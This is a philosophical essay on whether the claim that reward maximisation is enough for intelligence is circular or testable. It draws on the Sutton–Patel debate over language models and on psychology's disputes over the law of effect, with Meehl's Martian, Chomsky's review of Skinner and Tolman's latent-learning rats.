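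If we give a reward of 1 for each sensible reply, Block's machine and a thoughtful person both get the maximum, so we can't tell them apart by their total reward. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, finds a modest version of this problem in the marshmallow experiment, which offers children more marshmallows if they wait. A child who gets more may have foreseen the gain or got it by chance, and the number of marshmallows doesn't show which.

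The usual reply to Block is that the stored table would be too large to build. Suppose the judge has only ten sensible remarks to choose from at each turn. After 80 turns there are 10⁸⁰ possible conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block answered that his argument needs only a possible machine, because it is about what the word "intelligent" means. That seems right, but we can still use behaviour as evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that if a machine of limited size passes a long enough conversation, we can rule out a stored table. In Bayesian terms, a stored table is likely to pass only if it is impossibly large.

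Some critics also distrust Block's intuition about the toaster, because we have no experience of machines larger than the universe and we judge people's intelligence mostly by what they say and do. Someone who agrees with these critics can accept that the table is intelligent, even though it couldn't respond after the first hour of conversation.

Silver and colleagues can fairly reply that an enormous table would not fit in an agent. They define an agent as having limited capacity, such as a limited number of neurons, and argue that a rich world contains far more potential knowledge than any agent can hold. But this rules out only the table. A conditioned habit such as "at the junction, turn right" takes up almost no room, and in a simple warehouse it earns as much reward as a map. To rule out habits as well, we need an environment that keeps presenting new situations.

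### Is the explanation circular?

Roitblat's main objection, in his TechTalks article, is that the argument of "Reward is enough" is circular. He reduces it to three propositions: maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward is the measure of success in achieving them. Together, they amount to the claim that maximising reward is enough to produce the ability to maximise reward. He compares this to Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which a would-be doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. His own example is explaining wealth by the accumulation of money, when being wealthy just means having accumulated money.

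He adds that such rewards can "explain" any action afterwards but do not help to predict, outside the laboratory, which action will come next. He traces this fault to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's account of language, which Noam Chomsky attacked in 1959. He also accuses Silver and colleagues of confirmation bias, because they report data that agree with their hypothesis without considering other explanations. This restates the Bayes-factor argument that data that agree with a hypothesis support it only if they were less likely under the alternatives.

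The charge of circularity is correct for the word "intelligence". If we define intelligence as success in obtaining reward, no experiment could find a successful reward maximiser that lacks intelligence. But Silver and colleagues are mostly trying to explain perception, memory, language and social skill, which we can test for without mentioning reward. For example, an experimenter can let a squirrel hide nuts, wait a month and count how many it finds. We could then discover that squirrels keep themselves well fed without remembering where they put things.

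Their claim about general intelligence isn't circular either. They suggest that an agent can gain the ability to achieve many goals by pursuing a single reward in a single complex environment. This too could be false, because an agent might obtain a great deal of one reward and be useless at everything else.

Even the claim that opium causes sleep through its "dormitive virtue" has some content. It attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the doctor's soothing voice or the late hour, and a trial with a dummy pill could refute that. The explanation sounds foolish because it goes no further, whereas a pharmacologist can identify the substance and describe what it does to nerve cells. A reward explanation improves in the same way when someone can identify the reward independently of the behaviour, for example by measuring hunger in hours since the last meal.

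Roitblat also argues that reward is *not* enough, which seems to conflict with the charge of circularity. He writes that a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. Reward can only select among actions that already occur, and something else has to supply them. If this objection succeeds, the hypothesis is false. But a claim that is true by definition can't be false, so the two objections must apply to different readings of the hypothesis. It is empty if read as a definition, but it has content as a claim about what rewards can produce in a real mouse, and Roitblat's example is evidence against that claim.

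### How far the defence goes

Silver and colleagues anticipated the charge of triviality. They accept that a designer can, in principle, encode any behaviour by choosing a reward that induces it, for example by rewarding the agent whenever it identifies an object correctly or produces a grammatical sentence. Their own claim, which they call "much stronger", is that abilities arise *implicitly*, in the service of one of many possible rewards that correspond to practical goals.

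"Reward is Enough" changes the rewards in its examples to argue that different rewards can require the same abilities. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or its number of offspring, or that minimised pain, would also need to perceive, move and handle objects. So would a kitchen robot that maximised the healthiness of meals instead of cleanliness. With indicator rewards the opposite is true, because changing which policy is rewarded also changes the optimal behaviour.

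Choosing the rewards beforehand makes the reward story testable, even though every policy maximises some reward. Suppose someone trains agents in one rich environment with several simple rewards, chosen in advance, and then tests their memory. If Silver and colleagues are right, most of the agents that do well should have good memories, whereas if memory needs a goal of its own, most of them should not. The two views give the result different probabilities, so the Bayes factor will not be 1.

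The escape is incomplete, however, because the reward was only one of three adjustable parts. The other two are the environment, which has to be rich enough to demand the ability, and the agent, which has to be good at maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". If an agent trained by reward fails to develop language, a defender can always answer that its world did not require language or that its learning algorithm was too weak. Silver and colleagues state openly that the rate and degree to which abilities emerge will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the agent's built-in tendencies, and they offer no guarantee. Roitblat's mouse therefore can't refute them either, because a mouse that starves in a cave is not a good agent in that cave.

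The argument from many rewards has a further difficulty. If hunger, pain and pebbles all lead to perception, then knowing which of them drives an agent does little to explain why it can see. Most of the explanation lies in the environment, as with the squirrel in the bare cage, so the interesting predictions will be about environments. For example, we should expect animals that store food in thousands of places to have better spatial memory than close relatives that don't, even though both get hungry.

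### Innate or learned?

The adjustable parts matter most when researchers apply the hypothesis to an existing dispute, and one of the oldest is whether knowledge is inborn or comes from experience. Silver and colleagues give an example for each side. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions, so maximising reward requires innate knowledge. A human child may be born in the Arctic or in Africa and can't be born prepared for both polar bears and savannah, so maximising reward requires learning. Silver and colleagues conclude that a reward-maximising agent will contain innate knowledge "whenever required", through evolution or design, and will learn the rest.

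Reward can explain how gazelles recognise lions whether they are born with this knowledge or learn it from their mothers. But the word covers a different quantity in each case. For innate knowledge, it means reproductive success added up over generations, while for learned knowledge it means a signal inside one animal, such as relief from hunger. Both processes exist, and an account can reasonably include both. However, a nativist, who thinks that most knowledge is inborn, and an empiricist, who thinks that most of it comes from experience, can each adopt the account unchanged, so it does not support either of them against the other.

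AlphaZero is an example. Its designers said it learned from a blank slate, without human knowledge of the games beyond their rules. Roitblat replies in TechTalks that they had given it a great deal. It didn't have to learn that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it couldn't stack the stones in piles. Its network takes a board position as input and produces probabilities for moves, and it came with a method for searching through sequences of moves. An empiricist can point to the openings it discovered, and a nativist to the structure that made the discoveries possible. A reader commenting under Roitblat's article credited inherited structures to reward as well, arguing that survival and reproduction had shaped them.

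The 2021 article does make one claim on this subject that could prove false, which is that the balance shifts towards learned knowledge in richer and longer-lived environments. Biologists could test this by comparing related species that differ in lifespan and in the variety of their habitats. Finding that the long-lived species in varied habitats rely more on inborn responses would count against the account. Silver and colleagues add that the environment's demand for innate knowledge "cannot be operationalised", meaning that it cannot be turned into something an agent could acquire through experience, so this part of their account gives AI designers little guidance.

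### Predicting text or learning from experience?

Another dispute is about language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. They first learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous quantities of human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that this imitation can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't exceed them in important fields. They say further progress will come from agents that act, observe the consequences and learn from rewards in their environment. A footnote restates the reward-is-enough hypothesis and adds that the environment may include human interaction and feedback.

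Sutton was blunter in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he said that language models have no goal. Patel suggested that their goal is next-token prediction (a token is a word or piece of a word). "That's not a goal," Sutton replied. "It doesn't change the world." Patel later described the training as "very short-horizon RL", in which the model makes a guess and the guess is then checked. In a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he wrote that imitation learning is simply reinforcement learning with an episode one token long.

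The mathematics gives Patel some support. Write π(a) for the probability that the model assigns to token a, given the text so far, and x for the token that actually comes next. Ordinary training adjusts the model in the direction that raises log π(x), which mathematicians write as ∇log π(x). Reinforcement learning by policy gradient lets the model pick tokens at random according to π, and adjusts it in proportion to the reward that each one brings. The average adjustment is

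Σ π(a) × r(a) × ∇log π(a)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that the two adjustments are equal if r(a) is 1/π(x) for the true token and 0 for every other. Only the term for x survives, and the factors π(x) and 1/π(x) cancel. If the text runs "the cat sat on the" and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.2, the reward for "mat" is 5, and the reward for any other word is 0. This is an indicator reward with a weight attached, and the policy it pays for is that of whoever wrote the text.

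Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive the same kind of formula for supervised fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model copies expert answers. They stress that the reinforcement-learning description is "solely a theoretical lens", but it led them to remove the weight, which improved the models' results on mathematics tests. A redescription can therefore suggest good experiments even when it isn't evidence for anything by itself.

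The equivalence is also limited. In the example, the model picks "mat" one time in five and gets a reward of 5 when it does, so its average reward is 1. If it raises the probability of "mat" to 0.5, the reward drops to 2 and the average is still 1. Better prediction never raises the average, so it makes little sense to say that the model maximises this reward over training. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) makes the general point that such formulas match the gradient at each step, with the weights held fixed, but need not match the objective. It adds that the model still sees contexts written by people during this training, rather than contexts that result from its own earlier choices.

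The match is exact if we treat the model's whole forecast, the list of probabilities for all tokens, as its action, and the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true token as its reward. Maximising the expected reward is then the ordinary training objective. This is close to what Patel meant when he wrote that the model gets reward in proportion to how well it predicted. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) makes the reward explicit. In its method, a model reasons before it predicts how a text continues, and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation.

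So Patel can say that language models maximise reward while Sutton denies it. Sutton told Patel that "the reward function is arbitrary", and on that basis a reward for prediction is as valid as a reward for nuts. But he actually requires that the agent's actions change what happens to it next, and a forecast doesn't alter the text it forecasts. This requirement is sensible, and it separates the two kinds of training much better than the word "reward" does. However, the 2021 definitions don't include it. They allow a very wide range of environments, including ones that end after an episode and start again.

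Patel and Sutton treated evidence about children in a similar way. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but said imitation was a small addition to basic trial-and-error learning. The 2021 article goes further and suggests that reward may drive imitation too, as when a baby watches its mother. On this view, whether children copy or experiment, the explanation is that the behaviour brings reward.

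Comparing systems trained with and without human data is a better way to divide the credit. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, learned partly from human games. AlphaZero used none and became stronger. This is good evidence that human examples are unnecessary in Go, because anyone who thought them essential would have expected AlphaZero to fail. For mathematics, Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton credit its success to the second stage. Patel, discussing later language models that reached gold-medal standard, says they needed human data to get started and could not have got there from scratch through reward.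 Both explanations could be right, because success may require both human data and reward.

Sutton has since accepted that language models are part of the answer. He says they account for roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company he has founded to build agents that learn continually.

### General or specialised?

In December 2025 two researchers publicly disagreed about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, made that remark on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that he was "just plain incorrect". LeCun argues that humans are highly specialised, and seem general to themselves only because they rarely notice the problems they can't imagine. Hassabis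 said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite brain can be equally good at everything, but he thinks human brains can learn an extremely wide range of things.

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis was about the word "general". LeCun judged how general people are against all possible problems, while Hassabis judged it against other things that learn. The disagreement didn't come from opposite views of large language models. Fortune (2026) reported that a month later, in Davos, both men said these models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

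Hassabis and LeCun could each use the reward story told by Silver and colleagues to support his own side. Hassabis could cite their argument that a long and varied life requires a flexible ability to achieve many subgoals. LeCun could cite their remark that different rewards and environments may produce distinct forms of intelligence, each with an "incomparable" set of abilities, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. Whether people turn out to be general or specialised, a defender of the story can say that their environment required it.

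The same ambiguity came up when Patel interviewed Sutton and passed on a question from the philosopher Toby Ord about MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learned to play many games. Its designers had to train a separate copy for each game, and Ord wondered whether this showed a limit of reinforcement learning. Sutton answered that the designers had never aimed to build one agent for all the games, and that the idea is "totally general". He may well be right about their aims. But he could have cited a single agent that mastered every game as support, so it seems fair to count the separate copies at least slightly against him. How much they count depends on how likely such an agent would have been to succeed if someone had seriously tried to build it.

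Comparisons between people and machines also depend on which reward is chosen. Chen imagines giving both a puzzle game. The program's only reward is its score, while a person may sacrifice some points to enjoy the game more. If she scores lower, we can conclude that she is worse at puzzles, or that she is very good at maximising enjoyment. Chen points out that nobody can measure the person's internal reward well enough to compare it with the program's. So anyone who wants to can keep believing that human intelligence is superior, whatever the result, by switching the measure from score to enjoyment.

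### One proof and several claimants

A recent success in mathematics is relevant to both of the last two disputes. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The number of steps in the standard method grows with the square of the list's length, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could do substantially better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted this in October 2026 by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. In a note on the write-up that month, Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal model at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had produced the proof, and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it.

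A defender of learning from human text can say that the model drew on decades of published mathematics and could not have understood the question without it. Those who favour learning from experience can say that the model can't have copied the proof, because it appeared in no text, and that leading language models are also trained with rewards for solving problems correctly. Sutton's view allows for this success. He told Patel that mathematical problems differ from learning about the physical world, and that a system working on them can have the goal of finding the proof.

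On generality, Hassabis's side can point out that a system which also writes letters and computer programs has now found new mathematics. LeCun's side can reply that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because every step follows from earlier ones and mistakes can be found without physical experiments. Sutton would probably not accept the proof as evidence of good generalisation. When Patel cited Olympiad problems, Sutton answered that if there is only one way to get something right and a system finds it, that isn't generalisation. This seems too strict for proofs, since most theorems can be proved in several ways.

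To separate the effects of text prediction and rewarded practice, someone would have to compare differently trained versions of the model on the same problem, with the same number of attempts. One version would be trained only to predict text. If it found a proof about as often as the full model, rewarded practice would have added little here. If it never came close to a proof, Silver and Sutton's account would be much better supported. Another version would be trained only through rewarded practice with a proof checker, without any human mathematics. Patel's account predicts that this version would make no progress.

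## How did psychology deal with the same circularity?

Roitblat took his comparison with Skinner from a decades-long dispute among psychologists about whether reward explains learning. The dispute began with the *law of effect*, the principle that animals tend to repeat actions that have brought them rewards. Critics objected that researchers could identify a reward only by seeing that it had strengthened a response, which would reduce the law to the statement that whatever strengthens responses strengthens responses.

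### Thorndike's satisfiers

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the law of effect and based it partly on his studies of how animals solve problems. He held that when satisfaction closely follows a response, the connection between the situation and that response grows stronger, so the animal is more likely to respond the same way when the situation recurs. He also held that discomfort weakens the connection, and that greater satisfaction or discomfort changes it more.

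Thorndike defined satisfaction and discomfort by behaviour, to avoid guessing at animals' feelings. A satisfying state is one that "the animal does nothing to avoid" and often tries to reach or keep, while a discomforting one is one that it avoids and abandons. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, remarked that a critic could easily rewrite this as "The animal does what it does because it does it". He admitted that the parody was probably not entirely fair, but he thought that experimenters could usually tell whether something satisfied an animal only by seeing whether the animal learned, so they could not then give satisfaction as the cause of the learning. He complained that Thorndike's group had made no serious attempt to check in any other way whether its rewards were satisfying, and had simply assumed that hearing the word "Right" or winning a little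 money was. Thorndike's rival Edward Tolman argued that such events might work as signals instead, and hearing "Right" does give a person information as well as praise.

Thorndike's original definition can avoid the circularity. We can first watch whether a rat goes to a bowl of seeds left in the open, then test whether seeds strengthen a quite different response. The psychologist Ernest Hilgard defended Thorndike on these grounds in 1948. This defence does not cover Thorndike's later idea of an "O.K. reaction", an event in the nervous system that follows a successful act and confirms it. Postman objected that this reaction had no measurable properties, so researchers could infer it only after the animal had learned.

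Skinner defined a reinforcing stimulus by its power to strengthen a response. He added, "There is no circularity about this", because some stimuli turn out to have that power and others don't. He was right that it takes experiments to find out which ones do. But if all we know about a click is that it made a rat press a lever more often, calling the click a reinforcer adds nothing to that observation.

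Skinner's study of "superstitious" pigeons shows how easily researchers can call something reinforcement without enough evidence. He gave pigeons food at fixed intervals whatever they did, and each bird typically began to repeat some movement. Skinner inferred that the food had strengthened whatever the bird happened to be doing when it arrived. *On the “Strength” of Behavior* quotes the psychologist William Timberlake's complaint that Skinner had inferred reinforcement "solely from an outcome". Skinner knew from other experiments that food can strengthen a pigeon's responses, but he lacked evidence that it had done so here. He could have tested this by making sure that food never arrived just after the movement. If the bird still came to repeat it, the timing of the food was not the cause.

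### Meehl's visitor from Mars

In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), Meehl set out to show how a reinforcer could be defined by its effect on learning and still explain learning. He first separated two ordinary kinds of circularity. A definition is circular if it uses the word it defines, and a proof is circular if it assumes its conclusion. Skinner's definition of a reinforcer is not circular in the first sense, because we can count how often a rat turns right without using the idea of reward. The second kind doesn't apply either, because nobody had tried to prove the law by assuming it.

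Meehl traced the remaining discomfort to the fact that something always follows an action, if only the feeling of having moved. Whenever a response grows stronger, a theorist can therefore call something that came after it the reinforcer. In the same way, we can write an indicator reward for any policy.

Meehl saw little promise in other definitions of reinforcement. Defining it by pleasure does not work for rats, or for people who are unaware of their motives. The things that animals find rewarding have no obvious physical property in common. Some psychologists equated reinforcement with the reduction of a *drive*, an internal need such as hunger, but in 1950 nobody could specify the bodily events involved. Meehl therefore continued to define reinforcement by its effect and asked what an observer could discover with that definition.

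His observer is a Martian scientist who has never felt a need or a satisfaction. The Martian watches a rat in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left or right turn. At first the rat goes each way about equally often, but after more runs it turns right nearly every time. Nothing that happens before the runs accounts for the change, so the Martian looks at what follows a right turn and finds six things. The rat has twisted its body to the right. It is nearer to a green wall, to the North Pole and to a dynamo across campus. It is in a wooden box with knots in the wood, and it has found a cup of sunflower seeds.

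The Martian now varies these consequences in experiments on more rats. Changing any of the first five makes no difference, within wide limits. The rats go wherever the seeds are, and if there are no seeds they develop no preference. Seeds sometimes have no effect, mostly on rats that have eaten recently, so the Martian adds the feeding schedule to the finding. If a rat has eaten nothing for 23 hours, giving it seeds after right turns in this maze will make it turn right more often. Meehl calls a stimulus that strengthens some response in this way a *situational reinforcer*. The definition alone doesn't guarantee that any exist.

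Next the Martian tests whether the seeds strengthen other actions, and finds that hungry rats will also learn to press levers, pull chains, roll marbles and gnaw through paper for them. A *trans-situational reinforcer* is one that strengthens every response the animal can learn. Meehl counts a response as learnable if experience of any sort can strengthen it, so his definition doesn't depend on reward. An experimenter therefore can't call a response unlearnable merely because the seeds had no effect on it.

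From here the Martian can make two larger generalisations. Meehl's *Weak Law of Effect* is that all reinforcers are trans-situational. His *Strong Law of Effect* is that every learned increase in the strength of a response requires a trans-situational reinforcer. Each step could turn out to be false:

| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. | Hungry rats that find seeds on the right develop no preference for the right. |
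| Seeds strengthen every response a rat can learn. | Rats can learn to dig by some other means, but seeds never make them dig more. |
| Every reinforcer works on all learnable responses (Weak Law). | Some stimulus strengthens one response but fails with another that the animal is known to be able to learn. |
| All learning needs such a reinforcer (Strong Law). | An animal learns when no such reinforcer is present, or learns the same thing after the experimenter removes it. |

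So for Meehl, saying that a rat learned because it was rewarded means that something that followed the response can strengthen responses in this species, and that the rat would not have learned without it. He compares this to saying that a patient fell ill because the tuberculosis bacterium had invaded the body. The explanation leaves out how the bacterium does its damage, but a laboratory test could show that it is wrong.

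Experimenters still have to try a stimulus at least once to find out whether it reinforces anything, and Meehl thought it irrational to want a definition that would let them skip this test. But once tests have shown that substances containing sugar reinforce responses in species from rats to people, we can predict the effect of a sweet food that nobody has used in an experiment.

The scheme leaves defenders of the laws some room to explain away failures. Meehl thought it would be almost impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and drop it in a box for a food reward, although cats can learn to carry things. He attributed this to a stronger competing response, eating the liver. This explanation is reasonable because we can test it, for example by giving the cat a block of wood to carry instead. But if a defender blamed an unseen competing response every time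 a reward failed, no result could count against the law.

The Strong Law is harder to refute than the table suggests, because nobody can list everything that follows a response. Meehl imagined an extreme case in which rats come to prefer turning right and even the most thorough search finds no external consequence that affects the preference. He argued that even the idea that turning right is its own reward could have empirical content. An experimenter could block the bodily sensations of turning and see whether the preference still develops, or produce those sensations artificially whenever a rat lifts a paw and see whether it lifts the paw more often. An indicator reward for turning right fits the rats' original behaviour perfectly, but it doesn't predict the result of the paw experiment.

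### Chomsky on wanting and liking

Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) extended principles from animal experiments to human speech. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) called Skinner's definition of a reinforcer perfectly appropriate for laboratory studies of how the timing of rewards affects behaviour. He objected to how Skinner used the term outside the laboratory.

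According to Skinner, a child who imitates the sound of an aeroplane reinforces himself automatically. Artists find reinforcement in the effect of their works on other people, and writers may find it in readers who live centuries later. It can be reinforcing to bring someone bad news, or to "hear" one's own name when nobody has spoken it. Chomsky pointed out that on this usage a reinforcer need not reach the person, or even exist, as long as the person imagines it or hopes for it. He concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become a "cover term" for "X wants Y", "X likes Y" and "X wishes that Y were the case". The new phrase explained no more than the old ones and hid the differences between them. (Someone may want to finish a tedious book without liking it at all.)

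He found the same problem in Skinner's account of what causes speech. If a visitor looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner attributes the remark to subtle properties of the picture. But if the visitor had said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, Skinner would have had to attribute that remark to some other property. A picture has as many properties as we have ways of describing it, so we can always find one that fits the remark, but only after we have heard it.

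Chomsky made two points about the law of effect, and they have different answers. The first concerned the claim that reinforcement is *sufficient* for learning, so that a response grows stronger whenever a reinforcer follows it. This claim is empty if a reinforcer is defined as something that strengthens responses. The second concerned the claim that reinforcement is *necessary* for learning. Chomsky allowed that this claim might have content, depending on how one specifies the class of reinforcers. But it was also empty in Skinner's book, because Skinner had stretched the class so far that he could always find a reinforcer.

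Meehl had already answered the point about sufficiency. Sunflower seeds count as a reinforcer by definition once they have strengthened a rat's right turns. It is a further fact about rats that the seeds also strengthen chain-pulling. The Weak Law's claim about sufficiency could therefore be false, so Chomsky's criticism applies to Skinner's bare definition but not to Meehl's version of the law. Meehl and Chomsky largely agree about necessity, because Meehl's Strong Law also requires the theorist to identify a reinforcer that has been shown to work in another situation. The admiration of readers not yet born doesn't meet this requirement, because no experimenter could use it to teach a writer something else.

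### The defence of Skinner

Skinner did not reply to the review. In the extended edition of *Verbal Behavior*, he recalls that he received it as a 55-page typescript and stopped reading after half a dozen pages because he decided it missed the point. He later said he was glad that the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale had answered for him in 1970.

Palmer (2006), in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, summarises MacCorquodale's reply to Chomsky and adds his own. MacCorquodale agreed that Skinner's account of speech was an untested hypothesis, but pointed out that an untested hypothesis may be true. He thought we should assume that principles found in the laboratory hold outside it until they fail, since the laws of nature are unlikely to differ between the two. He also denied that Skinner's terms were mere paraphrases of everyday words, and objected that Chomsky had ignored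 Skinner's repeated insistence that several causes act on speech at once.

Chomsky answered MacCorquodale in a footnote in 1973. He wrote that he had been trying to show that Skinner's claims were false if taken literally and vacuous if taken loosely, not to disprove them. He argued that MacCorquodale had confirmed this by finding loose readings on which Skinner was right.

Palmer mainly argues that Skinner was interpreting everyday speech rather than reporting experiments. Scientists routinely make such interpretations. Astronomers, for example, can't experiment on the planets, so they apply principles that others have tested on a smaller scale. Palmer also shows that Skinner rejected the loose reading of his terms. Chomsky had written that when Skinner calls a hobby "reinforcing", he surely means that we enjoy it, and not that it makes us more likely to do whatever leads to it. Skinner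 noted that the second meaning "is precisely what I did claim".

This helps Skinner, because the literal claim can be tested. If a man's model railway is reinforcing, he should be more willing to do an unrelated chore when it earns him an hour with the railway. The comparison with astronomy helps Skinner less, because astronomers can work out a planet's mass from one set of observations and use it to predict others, such as the date of an eclipse. Skinner needed a similar way to identify what reinforces a speaker before hearing what the speaker said, and in Chomsky's examples he had none.

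Palmer gives the example of a joke. People seldom tell the same joke twice to the same listeners, even when it got a big laugh. Palmer explains that laughter strengthens the tendency to tell the joke to a *new* audience. An experimenter could test this by comparing how often people repeat jokes that got a laugh with how often they repeat jokes that did not. But Palmer introduces the new audience to deal with an apparent exception, and if theorists added a condition for every exception, the explanation would no longer predict anything.

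Reinforcement has some effect on speech. Chomsky himself cited a survey of several dozen experiments, most of which succeeded in changing what people said by rewarding them with words such as "good". In one type of experiment, the experimenter expressed approval when speakers used plural nouns, and they used more of them, usually without noticing. Palmer adds that therapists use reinforcement to teach speech to autistic children. But neither the experiments nor the therapy shows that children need such rewards to learn their first language. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, which takes a more favourable view of reinforcement than most textbooks, concedes that Skinner overstated his case.

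### Rats that learned without food

Experiments with rats had cast doubt on the claim that learning requires reward long before the dispute about language. Many psychologists of the time thought of learning as strengthening links between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite comparison, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. On this view, a rat in a maze learns a series of turns, one for each junction, and the food at the end strengthens them.

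In 1929 Hugh Blodgett let rats explore a maze without reward. When he then introduced food, they made far fewer errors than before, a markedly larger drop than in rats that had not explored. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, because the rats gave little sign of what they had learned until they had a use for it.

Tolman and his colleague Charles Honzik published the best-known version in 1930. They gave each hungry rat one run a day for 17 days and counted its errors. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook summary of the data, describes three groups:

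| Group | Days 1–10 | Days 11–17 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fed | Food in the goal box | Food in the goal box | Fell steadily |
| Never fed | No food | No food | Fell only a little |
| Fed late | No food | Food in the goal box | Fell sharply on day 12 |

The rats in the third group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so the food could not affect their performance until day 12. That day they did as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Ormrod (2008) notes that they later did even better.

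On day 12, after finding food in the maze only once, the late-fed rats caught up with rats that had found it eleven times. If food worked only by gradually strengthening the correct turns, they should have done about as well as the always-fed rats had on day 2, after finding food once. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had been learning the layout of the maze all along but had not used this knowledge because they had no reason to hurry. In 1956 Hilgard reviewed a large and partly conflicting literature and wrote that latent learning undoubtedly occurs under the right conditions.

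### When may a theorist add a drive?

Defenders of the law of effect had several replies. Meehl noticed that the Strong Law, as he had stated it, survives Blodgett's experiment, because the big drop in errors follows a reward. The law doesn't specify how much reward is necessary or how quickly it works. A defender could add that weak reinforcement during the early runs makes strong reinforcement work faster later.

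That reply requires some weak reinforcement in an empty maze, and leaving the maze is one possible source. *Tell me why*, a recent article on memory, attributes the slight improvement of Tolman and Honzik's never-fed rats to escape from the maze, which it calls "a small reward". Other theorists proposed that rats have an exploratory drive, a need to explore that the early runs had reduced.

Meehl saw "no harm" in inventing a hypothesis to protect the law, provided that some other experiment could in principle confirm it. For example, if leaving the maze is rewarding, rats should learn to press a lever that gets them out. They should also improve less in the maze if the experimenter lifts them out at random places instead of at the goal. A theorist who accepts these tests has made a new claim about rats, whereas one who infers the reward from the improvement alone has written an indicator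 reward.

The exploratory drive was at first a weak rescue by this standard, but it later gained support. Chomsky lists experiments in which rats learned to choose the arm of a maze that led to a more complicated maze, with no reward except the chance to run through it. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was 30 seconds of looking out of a window. Chomsky used these results against the theory that learning requires the reduction of a drive, on the grounds that the only evidence for drives such as curiosity was the learning they were supposed to explain. This objection seems too harsh, because if the chance to explore strengthens several different responses, we have much the same evidence that it is a reinforcer as the Martian had for sunflower seeds.

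But showing that curiosity is a reward does not explain Tolman and Honzik's result. A curious rat should find a blind alley at least as interesting as the correct path, so exploration should have strengthened wrong turns as well as right ones. Yet the rats avoided the blind alleys as soon as there was food in the goal box. Curiosity may explain why they gathered information about the maze. To explain how one feeding changed their choices at so many junctions, we have to suppose that they had learned where the paths led, and not just acquired a stronger tendency to make certain turns. Counting curiosity as a reward might save the claim that all learning needs some reward, but not the claim that learning only strengthens connections between stimuli and responses.

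Other rescues were never tested this way. Chomsky quotes the psychologist J. S. Brown, who admitted that an ingenious theorist could probably find "some fragment of fear, insecurity, frustration, or whatever" in every such experiment and insist that the animal had learned by reducing it. Chomsky replied that an ingenious believer in phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning objects, could have done the same. He thought Skinner's version was even harder to refute. When a child watches an adult use a comb and then tries to comb his own hair, Skinner can say that the child finds it reinforcing to behave like the adult. Some circumstance accompanies every action, and Skinner's usage lets us call any such circumstance reinforcement.

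### Do internal states make the difference?

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that the reward-is-enough hypothesis overlaps substantially with Skinner's radical behaviourism. Silver and colleagues had already distinguished the two by appealing to internal states. Their agent acts on its whole history, not just the present stimulus, and they define knowledge as information inside the agent.

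*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* explains latent learning with a method from reinforcement learning. A *successor representation* records, for each place, how often the agent can expect to visit every other place from there, with later visits counting for less. The agent can build this record without any reward. For simplicity, suppose a rat has always walked straight down a corridor to the goal box, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The entries for the goal box are 0.9 from one step away, 0.81 from two steps and 0.729 from three. If the rat then finds food worth 10 in the goal box, it can multiply each entry by 10 to get values of 9, 8.1 and 7.29. One feeding therefore gives every place in the corridor its value, which is needed to explain the rats' behaviour on day 12 of the experiment.

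The record depends on how the agent moved while building it, so what a rat does before the food arrives should affect its later learning. Karn and Munn compared rats that had explored the maze beforehand, rats that had only got used to confinement and rats with no earlier exposure, and found that the groups differed significantly in how they later learned to find the reward.

Latent learning therefore counts against the Strong Law but not against the 2021 hypothesis, which doesn't require a reward for each thing an animal learns. Silver and colleagues can say that rats learn the layout of places where they get no reward because animals that can do this find more food in the long run. This is a weaker claim about any particular rat, and a maze experiment can't test it directly.

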